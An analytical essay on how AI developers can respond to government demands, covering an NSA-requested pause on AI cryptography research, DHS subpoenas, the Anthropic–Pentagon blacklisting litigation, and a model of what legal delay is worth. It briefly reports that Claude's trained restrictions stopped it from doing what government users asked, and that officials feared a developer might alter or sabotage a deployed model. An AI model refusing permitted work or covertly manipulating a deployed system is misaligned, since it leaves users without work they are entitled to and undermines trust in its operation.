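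VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had paused. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that they had, at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. One of them said Anthropic lost almost two months of work.

The NSA has also drafted rules and shared them with the companies. Under the draft, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency is considering whether to require a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

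No legal basis for the pause has become public. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their research, but adds that its authority to do so is unclear. Reuters called it a request and could not determine whether the proposed rules would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA is an intelligence agency with no general power to regulate private research, so a binding rule would probably have to come from elsewhere. The Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic, has traditionally controlled cryptography exports.

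The companies' own account leaves the question open. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses they had found and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. They did not mention a pause or an NSA request, and they cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

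Three days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," and was working with the companies to protect their technology and staff from foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause.

A company has good reasons to cooperate with a request like this. Weak encryption endangers banks, hospitals and governments, and the company can resume its research if the pause turns out to be a mistake. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when." The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian disagreed, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The proposed rules could also shut out foreign experts who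 work for US developers.

None of these arguments justifies leaving the request informal. A two-page letter could have stated whether the companies were free to refuse, what counted as cryptography research, and when the NSA would review the pause. It could have stayed secret while the weaknesses were dangerous. Without an end date, a pause that began as a sensible precaution can last for months because nobody has to decide whether to continue it.

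Approvals designed to control access to models would not have caught this request, because a manager can stop a project by moving people to other work without involving a keyholder. The intake procedure therefore has to cover requests to stop research, delay a release or withhold a result, as well as requests for access.

Officials' other powers affect how free a company feels to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime." A company that expects the NSA to examine its next model may find it hard to refuse an informal request about cryptography.

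### Persuasion, coercion and proof

US officials may criticize companies and try to persuade them, but the First Amendment forbids them to use the threat of official punishment to make a private company suppress speech. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation and usually reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done in response.

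The distributor withdrew the books. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but the Court considered what the notices and visits meant to the distributor and held the system unconstitutional. Because the commission had put its hints in writing, the publishers who sued could prove them.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group's most damaging allegation was that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She had also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups.

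The Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. The test is whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and any mention of consequences.

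An official who knows this test can write a courteous letter and leave the threat for a meeting, so a written request is only part of the evidence a company needs. Two employees should attend any meeting about a request, and each should write down the official's words the same day, before they compare notes. A record of a specific remark, such as "She mentioned our pending license," is much more useful to a court than an impression such as "the meeting was tense."

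Even good evidence may not lead to compensation. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows that even a large record of informal government pressure may not be enough to get a court order against it. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The record ran to more than 26,000 pages, but the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials because they could not connect particular removals to particular officials' pressure. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun tightening their rules before some of the contacts took place. The Court did not decide whether anyone had been coerced.

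An AI researcher whose cryptography project stopped in October would face a similar problem, because the employer also wanted to keep dangerous findings secret and might have stopped the work anyway. The best evidence would be a dated entry, made before the official called, showing that the company planned to continue, followed by entries for the request and the decision to stop. The company should therefore record its existing plan for any project an official asks about, and its own reasons for changing the plan.

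The researcher would also have to show that the pause suppressed speech. Publishing a result is plainly speech, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Running a model privately to search for weaknesses is harder to classify. A request for access to an unrestricted model fits these precedents less well, because the official wants the company to hand something over, not to silence anyone. The company would usually do better to argue that the official had no authority to demand access.

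The publishers, the gun group and the social media users brought the three Supreme Court cases. The businesses under pressure (the distributor, Lloyd's and the platforms) did not sue, and they had commercial reasons to go along. An AI developer that sells to the government or wants its next model approved may also decide not to sue. A researcher, customer or competitor who sued instead would have to get the developer's intake records through the court, so the developer should keep them even if it doesn't intend to use them itself.

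## Making the government defend its demand in court

Once an official has put a demand in writing and named a legal power, the company can comply, negotiate a narrower demand, notify the person it concerns, or refuse and make the agency seek enforcement. It can also combine these responses. For example, a lawyer might negotiate a request for "all records since 2020" down to a single month, warn the user, and hand over that month's records only if the user doesn't object in time.

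Negotiation is usually the cheapest option. Agencies often ask for more than they need, and a narrow demand is easier for them to defend in court. Notifying the user brings in someone with more reason to fight, because the user may lose a job or a visa, while the company loses little by giving up a name.

An administrative subpoena is the safest demand for a company to refuse, because the agency then has to go to court to enforce it. A company that objects to a Defense Production Act order has to be the first to go to court.

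When the government demands a model, the developer can't use one of these options, because there is no single user to notify. The demand might harm the people an agency later uses the model against, but nobody yet knows who they are.

### Fifteen demands from Homeland Security

In 2025 and 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used administrative subpoenas to identify people who had criticized the government, attended protests or documented the work of ICE, the department's immigration agency. These subpoenas can obtain a subscriber's name, address, IP address and session times, but not the content of messages.

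The fullest public list comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that considers the subpoenas unlawful. The list has 15 entries, and its last dated event is from May 2026.

| Outcome | Entries | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| DHS withdrew the demand after a court challenge | 5 | Six Southern California accounts on Meta (24 November 2025); a Pennsylvania group's Instagram and Facebook accounts, listed separately (16 January 2026); a retired Philadelphia man who had emailed criticism to a prosecutor (5 February 2026); a user called "Tired_Thumb" (27 March 2026) |
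| DHS withdrew it, with no court challenge listed | 4 | Two subpoenas about the student Momodou Taal (issued March 2025); a Reddit account (first half of 2025); an X user called "podslurp" (May 2026) |
| The company handed over data | 3 | Google (8 May 2025); PayPal and Venmo (20 March 2026); T-Mobile (12 April 2026) |
| Unresolved | 2 | A critic of the president, in court (issued 4 February 2026); ten YouTube accounts, after Google objected (7 April 2026) |
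| Mixed | 1 | Eleven Reddit accounts, with three subpoenas withdrawn and no outcome given for the rest (second half of 2025) |

DHS withdrew nine of the 15 listed demands, companies complied with three, two were unresolved, and one had a mixed outcome. Six of the 15 had reached a court. DHS withdrew five of those and the sixth was pending, so the list contains no ruling on whether any of the subpoenas was lawful.

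The government sometimes withdrew a demand before the dispute reached court. DHS withdrew one of the Reddit subpoenas after the company only asked questions about it, and three more after the company objected.

The one Google disclosure on the list concerned Amandla Thomas-Johnson, an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. DHS issued the subpoena on 1 April 2025, and Google gave ICE the data 37 days later. Google had promised to notify users before handing their data to law enforcement. EFF accuses it of breaking that promise and has asked the attorneys general of California and New York to investigate. Notifying a user after the disclosure is too late to protect the data, because a court cannot undo what ICE has learned.

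Two demands in April 2026 show how much depends on the company. DHS asked Google about YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church, including journalist Georgia Fort's, and Google objected within four days. Nine days after the first demand, DHS asked T-Mobile about Fort and others, and T-Mobile handed over data the same day.

### Why nine out of fifteen is misleading

The list makes challenges look more common and more successful than they probably are. DHS reportedly sent hundreds of these subpoenas, and most never became public. The public usually learns of a case only if the company warns the user and the user finds a lawyer, or if the company describes it in a transparency report. EFF calls the list a likely undercount.

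The 15 entries include at least 12 withdrawn subpoenas, counting Reddit's three. If DHS sent a hypothetical 300 subpoenas in all and withdrew no others, its withdrawal rate would be 4%. Reddit reports receiving 21 DHS subpoenas in the second half of 2025, and EFF lists three of them, or one in seven, as withdrawn. Some of the 21 may have been routine requests that nobody had reason to fight.

The challenged subpoenas were also probably weaker than average. Lawyers who work for free choose cases they expect to win, and a retired man who emailed a prosecutor is a more sympathetic client than a suspected smuggler. A company that refused every subpoena would therefore see a smaller share withdrawn than these figures suggest. But DHS may have dropped some demands after a private call from a company lawyer, and those would be missing from the list too.

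When an agency withdraws a demand, the user is protected but the legal question stays open, so the agency can issue a similar demand about someone else. Seven of the 15 entries rely on a customs statute that DHS's inspector general has previously found the department misusing. DHS withdrew two of those demands in January 2026, when the Pennsylvania group took the department to court. By mid-April it had issued at least five more under the same statute.

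A withdrawal does not always end the matter for the user, either. In two of the nine cases, the government replaced the subpoena with one from a grand jury, which investigates crimes. Courts presume that grand jury subpoenas are reasonable, which makes them harder to resist.

In February 2026, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California asked ten technology companies to insist on a court order before complying with any DHS subpoena. That would remove most of the selection problem, because DHS would have to defend its weak demands as well as its strong ones. It would also slow down legitimate investigations, and if a judge approved the first few dozen subpoenas, later refusals might be pointless.

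### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a demand that the company was free to refuse. The most detailed account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out undisputed facts.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, officials told Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

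Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy for AI contracts followed on 9 January 2026. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access.

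President Trump acted before the deadline, posting an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

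Hegseth relied on two statutes, each of which had to be challenged in a different court. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review an exclusion under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

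| Government action | What it did | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin found unlawful retaliation by the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban |
| Designation under the older procurement law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin found it unlawful and retaliatory |
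| Exclusion under the 2018 act, 3 March | Kept Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including when contractors supplied it | The appeals court upheld it, 2–1 |

### What the California judge found in the record

Lin blocked the first three actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on all three. She relied heavily on documents the government had to produce.

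The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only after officials assess the risk, the secretary determines in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and he tells Congress which ones he considered. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees and did not discuss any milder measure in them.

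Because the government had put its reasons in writing, Anthropic could also answer them with evidence. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin treated the shifting reasons as a sign that the government had not given its true ones.

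To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Much of the evidence on motive came from Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

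The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon vetted and praised the company, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court it feared that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the new terms would not have prevented the punishment, which made it harder for the government to argue that it had punished the company for refusing them.

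Anthropic's records also helped. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, had attended the 24 February meeting, and the government did not dispute her account. Lin counted the threat Heck described against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and such a company is hard to present as a saboteur. Michael's "very close" email was missing from the official record, so Lin admitted it separately as evidence of pretext, though she did not need it to reach her conclusion.

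Even this ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Lin objected to the boycott, the government-wide ban and the label. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other exclusion

The government's argument is much stronger if limited to the Pentagon's own systems. An army can reasonably refuse to depend on a product that may decline a task during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. Canceling Anthropic's contracts would not have ended that dependence, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon.

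The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

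Lin had read similar facts very differently. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Different wording in the two statutes explains part of the split. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required, so its analysis depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

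Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she concluded from the act's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

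Henderson's reading seems to me to fit the purpose of the wording better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions.

The majority can reply that when Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, it already had a law limited to adversaries, which suggests it wanted a wider power.

The two courts disagree on the Constitution. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The 2018 act normally requires that too, but it lets the Pentagon give notice afterwards if national security makes the matter urgent. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic got a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, and that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

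Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not announced whether it would take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases.

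### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic risked far more than the contract it was negotiating. It estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defense.

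The injunction of 26 March prevented much of this damage. But on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the two sides' interests and described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." As a result, MeriTalk reported that month, Anthropic was out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

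A company that refuses publicly may anger officials more, but it gains legal protection. Lin's retaliation ruling depended on Amodei's public statements. If Anthropic had refused in a private email and the Pentagon had quietly excluded it, the court would have had much less speech to protect and much less evidence that the Pentagon meant to punish the company for it.

The decision of 25 September also creates a problem for internal controls. Anthropic did well in the California case partly because it had no way to interfere with a model the Pentagon had already deployed. If a developer instead kept a lock on delivered models that three keyholders had to open, the Pentagon could, under the majority's reading, cite that lock as a reason to exclude the developer. Controls on what happens before delivery are less exposed, although the majority also counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains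 into Claude. A developer that wants defense work may therefore have to give up any veto over delivered models.

### When a challenge works

Formal procedure let Anthropic challenge the government's reasons, and forced the government to abandon the boycott and its claim about mid-operation interference. But Claude was still excluded from the Pentagon. That exclusion also followed formal procedure, as a written determination under a named power.

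The people who challenged DHS subpoenas did better than Anthropic largely because delay helped them. A user stays anonymous while a company withholds the name, and the agency has to ask a judge to order its disclosure. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took effect immediately, so Anthropic had to ask judges to undo it and had been shut out for more than six months by the time it lost.

The two agencies also had different incentives to fight. DHS would lose little by dropping one subpoena, while a ruling against its use of the customs statute might have ended the practice. The secretary and the president had publicly announced the Pentagon's position, and the Pentagon could ask for the deference that judges give to military decisions in wartime.

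A judge can keep a name secret or stop a boycott, but will rarely make an army buy software it doesn't trust. A developer should therefore expect litigation to protect its data and its other customers, but plan on losing the business of the agency it refused.

Some demands to AI developers will look much more like the DHS subpoenas. If an agency issued an administrative subpoena for the names of keyholders who objected to an earlier order, the developer could refuse and wait for the agency to go to court. It should also tell the keyholders at once, unless the law forbids it, so they can hire their own lawyers and object before anyone hands over their names.

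## Estimating what delay is worth

A company gains time when it refuses a subpoena and waits for the agency to go to court, or when its approvals or engineering work take a while. Past cases give a rough idea of how long each kind of delay lasts and what companies have gained from it.

| Source of delay | Usual length | How a government can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by keyholders | Hours or days | Put a deadline in the order |
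| Engineering work | Weeks | Lend staff or computing power, or accept a cruder result |
| Litigation | Weeks to months | Ask for a fast schedule, oppose any suspension of the order, seek daily fines |

An order shortens the time approvals take more than it shortens any other delay. Engineering is harder to speed up. In 2016 Apple estimated that six to ten people would need two to four weeks to write software the FBI wanted, though AI agents will probably shorten that kind of work. Only litigation regularly lasts for months, because officials can ask an independent judge to rule quickly but cannot set the date of the ruling.

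These delays overlap, so adding them together overstates the total. If engineers prepare what the government wants while the lawyers argue against the order, as happened at Yahoo, the engineering adds no further delay once the company loses.

### Yahoo's six months

The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, let two senior officials order communications companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad. Most of the dates below come from the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a Justice Department official's sworn account that stayed secret for six years.

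| Date | Event | Days since the directives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2007 | Officials serve the directives, and Yahoo refuses to comply without a court order | 0 |
| 21 November | The government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel Yahoo | 13 |
| 25 April 2008 | Judge Reggie Walton orders Yahoo to comply | 169 |
| 6 May | Yahoo asks for a stay, which would suspend the order during its appeal, and says it will not start before the court decides | 180 |
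| 9 May | The government asks for fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Walton denies the stay | 183 |
| 12 May | Yahoo begins to comply | 186 |
| 22 August | The appeals court upholds the directives | 288 |

The first 13 days passed partly because officials had expected Yahoo to file a challenge itself. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Docket 105B(g) 07-01* (2014) covers the next five months. Both sides had filed their main arguments by 21 December. Judge Walton then asked for more on whether Yahoo could raise its customers' rights, how the surveillance would work technically, and what the Constitution and the statute required. The last brief arrived on 19 March, and he took another 37 days to issue a 98-page opinion. Most of the delay therefore came from the judge's careful consideration of these questions.

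The delay ended quickly after Walton ruled. The government's proposed fine would have doubled every week, but it would have applied only if Walton denied the stay and Yahoo had still not begun complying 24 hours later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014). Yahoo's lawyers calculate in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that the fines would have passed $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second. Under the same formula, they would have reached roughly $50 billion by the appeal ruling 15 weeks later, about seven times Yahoo's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, as reported by the NZ Herald. The Justice Department later defended the threat by pointing out that it sought penalties only after Yahoo had lost and still refused to comply.

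Yahoo had already prepared to comply in case it lost. By 14 May it was monitoring every account on the government's list that it could find on its systems, as Yahoo (2014) reported to the court. The surveillance ran for more than three months before the appeals court decided whether it was lawful.

The six-month delay gave other people time to act, though it did not stop the surveillance. The law required the Attorney General to tell congressional committees about companies that disobeyed directives. Yahoo's refusal to comply in November also led to court briefs. Staff of two Senate committees asked for these while considering new surveillance legislation, according to case files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Response to the Court's March 14, 2016 Order* (2016). The court let the government share the briefs with Yahoo's name removed.

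The president signed the replacement law on 10 July 2008, while Yahoo's appeal was pending. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, the law required a judge to approve surveillance of Americans abroad, which the Attorney General had previously approved alone. It is unclear whether Yahoo's arguments influenced that change.

Yahoo did win one point. Both courts rejected the government's argument that a company could not object on the basis of its customers' constitutional rights. ZwillGen considers this victory alone worth the fight, because otherwise nobody could have challenged such orders until prosecutors used the results in a criminal case. Congress wrote the right to challenge into the new law.

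### How delay let the FBI find another way into an iPhone

Apple's public dispute with the FBI concerned a locked iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2015 | The FBI seizes the phone |
| 16 February 2016 | A judge orders Apple to help unlock it, after hearing only from the government |
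| 25 February | Apple formally opposes the order |
| 16 March | An outside company tells the FBI that it may have a solution |
| 20 March | The company demonstrates it to FBI leaders |
| 21 March | The judge cancels the next day's hearing and suspends the order |
| 28 March | The government reports that it has opened the phone and asks the judge to withdraw the order |

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. About two weeks after the California order, a federal judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case (JURIST, *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone*, 2016). He held that the act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered but not granted. His ruling did not bind the California judge, but it gave Apple a recent decision to cite.

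Apple never found out whether it would have won, because the FBI no longer needed its help. In *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau had been slow to look for help elsewhere. On 11 February the head of one of its technical units heard at a meeting that colleagues were stuck. He knew a supplier was almost 90% of the way to a solution, so he asked it to hurry. He had stayed out of the case until then because he believed his unit's classified techniques could not be used in criminal investigations.

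Apple resisted for 41 days, from the order until the government withdrew. Apple avoided writing the software, and the government did not get a ruling that it could use against other companies. But the delay did nothing to keep the phone locked, because the supplier used the time to finish its work on unlocking it. How much a delay achieves depends on what the company is trying to protect. An AI developer may avoid taking part itself while an agency gets an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

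### Lavabit's forty days

On 28 June 2013 a judge ordered Lavabit, the small email service that Edward Snowden used, to help the FBI record who was contacting one user. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the FBI demanded the keys that protected the traffic of all roughly 400,000 users. Levison went to a hearing in July without a lawyer.

On 1 August a judge gave Levison a day to hand over the keys. He supplied them as 11 pages of type too small for the FBI to use. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison handed over usable keys on 7 August and closed the service the next day. By the time he complied, he owed about $10,000 in fines. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014.

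Once Lavabit closed, there was no new mail for the FBI to intercept with the keys. The 40 days mattered mainly because they let Levison close the service before the FBI had been reading traffic for weeks. A developer that has handed over a copy of a model's weights can't stop the agency from using them by closing, because the agency can keep running the copy.

### A simple model

Suppose events that could stop or narrow a demand, such as a court ruling, a vote in Congress or a change of mind by officials, arrive at random at an average rate h. The chance that none arrives during a delay of length T is e^(−hT), so the chance that at least one arrives in time is 1 − e^(−hT). If the government also has a chance s of getting the same capability elsewhere in the meantime, the delay helps with probability (1 − s)(1 − e^(−hT)).

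The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on one useful event every 20 weeks on average (h = 0.05 a week) and an 80% chance that the government finds another supplier (s = 0.8).

| Delay | Chance that an event arrives in time | Chance that the delay helps, allowing for other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as for approvals | 2% | 0.4% |
| 6 weeks, as for Apple and Lavabit | 26% | 5% |
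| 26 weeks, as for Yahoo | 73% | 15% |

Raising h helps as much as lengthening T by the same factor, because the first probability depends only on their product. If useful events became four times as frequent, a six-week delay would give a 70% chance that one arrives in time, almost as much as 26 weeks at the old rate. A company can raise h by having its court papers ready and by telling legislators and the public about the demand where the law allows. Apple could publicize the demand it faced, but Yahoo had to argue in secret. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and many others filed briefs supporting Apple within two weeks of its formal opposition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

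Reducing s matters just as much. If the chance of finding another supplier falls from 80% to 40%, the value of any delay triples.

Treating s as fixed overstates the value of long delays, because the government will keep looking for a substitute while it waits. If substitutes arrive at a rate k, and the outcome depends on whether a substitute or a useful event comes first, the chance that the delay helps is h/(h + k) × (1 − e^(−(h + k)T)). With h still at 0.05 and k at 0.1 a week, that chance is about 20% after six weeks and 33% after 26, and it never exceeds a third however long the company holds out.

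Real events also happen on particular dates. If a hearing is ten days away, a delay may decide the case if it lasts eleven days but achieves nothing if it lasts nine. Some dates that look promising do not matter. Much of the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, during Yahoo's case, but Congress had kept existing directives in force until their own expiry dates.

### Rival developers, open weights and fast power grabs

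For ordinary military work, s is probably high. While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contract limits in February 2026, it threatened to turn to Google, OpenAI or xAI instead. xAI reportedly agreed that same week, before Anthropic's deadline, to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

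Claude was then the only model built into the military's classified systems, and signing a contract with another developer did not immediately replace it. A government may also want something that only one company has, such as a model that is much better than its rivals at finding security flaws. In those cases s is lower, at least for a while. Just Security urges the leading developers to refuse unrestricted access together, since few companies make frontier models. That would lower s for all of them, but each company could win a large contract by granting the access that the others refuse.

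Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long delay is useful. A government can train the safeguards out of such a model without asking any keyholder. Suppose, to invent a figure, that open-weight models match the best closed ones after six months. If a government demands a closed model that is already three months old, a lawsuit as long as Yahoo's will outlast the model's remaining lead. Delay then protects only the newest models, which are also the ones a government is most likely to want.

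Litigation is worth very little against a power grab unless a judge can act within hours, because the power grab may be over in days. If a leader needs an unrestricted model only for the week in which troops occupy the legislature, a court ruling six months later is useless.

Approvals may be worth more, because useful events arrive much faster in a crisis. When South Korea's president declared martial law late one evening in December 2024, the National Assembly voted to end it about two and a half hours later. Suppose such an event arrives on average every three hours. A six-hour delay then gives an 86% chance that one comes in time. Keyholders could create that delay by insisting on reading an order before they sign.

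The developer's approval requirements delay only a leader who still has to ask for access. If the army already has the model on its own computers, they cause no delay. A careful plotter would get access months earlier under an ordinary pretext, when nobody is alarmed and events that could stop the plot are rare. The developer should therefore examine routine requests for lasting access at least as carefully as dramatic ones.

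### When delay does harm

Most government demands are probably legitimate, and some are urgent. Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, made this argument against Yahoo in *Declaration* (2014), a sworn statement that the company's lawyers could not read at the time. He told the court that international terrorists used Yahoo to communicate, and that every day Yahoo refused to comply, the government lost intelligence that "may never be recovered."

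Yahoo had argued that the government could use an existing emergency procedure to start surveillance before getting a judge's approval. McConnell answered that the procedure was too slow and demanding for most targets. The Attorney General first had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and the government then had 72 hours to apply to the court. Details of what the government lost remain classified, so outsiders cannot properly assess his claim. But his answer shows that the emergency procedure covered only the highest-priority cases and that the delay hurt surveillance of the rest.

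Sometimes the government causes more of the delay than the company does. After the FBI seized the San Bernardino phone, 70 days passed before the unit chief started calling his suppliers, which is longer than Apple's entire resistance lasted.

Even so, delaying every demand would be a bad policy. Suppose a developer receives 200 demands, 20 of them improper, and delays each by six weeks. With the invented numbers above, the delay helps against about one of the 20 improper demands, while the 180 legitimate ones wait a combined 1,080 weeks.

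A developer should therefore keep long delays for demands whose legality its lawyers seriously doubt and for steps that nobody can undo. When Yahoo asked for a stay, it argued that officials cannot forget private messages they have already read. Copying a model's weights is just as hard to reverse. If an agency urgently needs a model's help, the developer can often provide supervised access on its own computers the same day, while a court considers whether it must hand over a copy. The agency gets most of what it needs, and the developer can cut off access if it wins in court. This would not satisfy an agency that needs the model on a classified network.

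### Lost cases and other companies

A company that goes to court and loses may leave other companies worse off. On 1 May 2008, six days after Walton ruled against Yahoo, the government asked permission to describe the sealed ruling to other companies that had received directives. Walton agreed the next day but warned officials "to take special care" to describe it accurately, because those companies could not read it themselves. On 14 May a judge also let the government show them redacted copies.

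The government had listed four points it wanted to discuss, including its victory, the lawfulness of the directives and the companies' immunity from lawsuits. The list omitted the one argument Yahoo had won, that a company may raise its customers' rights. A general counsel who heard only the four points would have had little reason to hire a litigator.

ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* relays a Washington Post report that officials showed case documents to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over customer information. According to Nextgov's *How Yahoo Fought PRISM — and Lost* (2013), the New York Times similarly reported that the published appeal ruling put other companies on notice that they need not even try a challenge.

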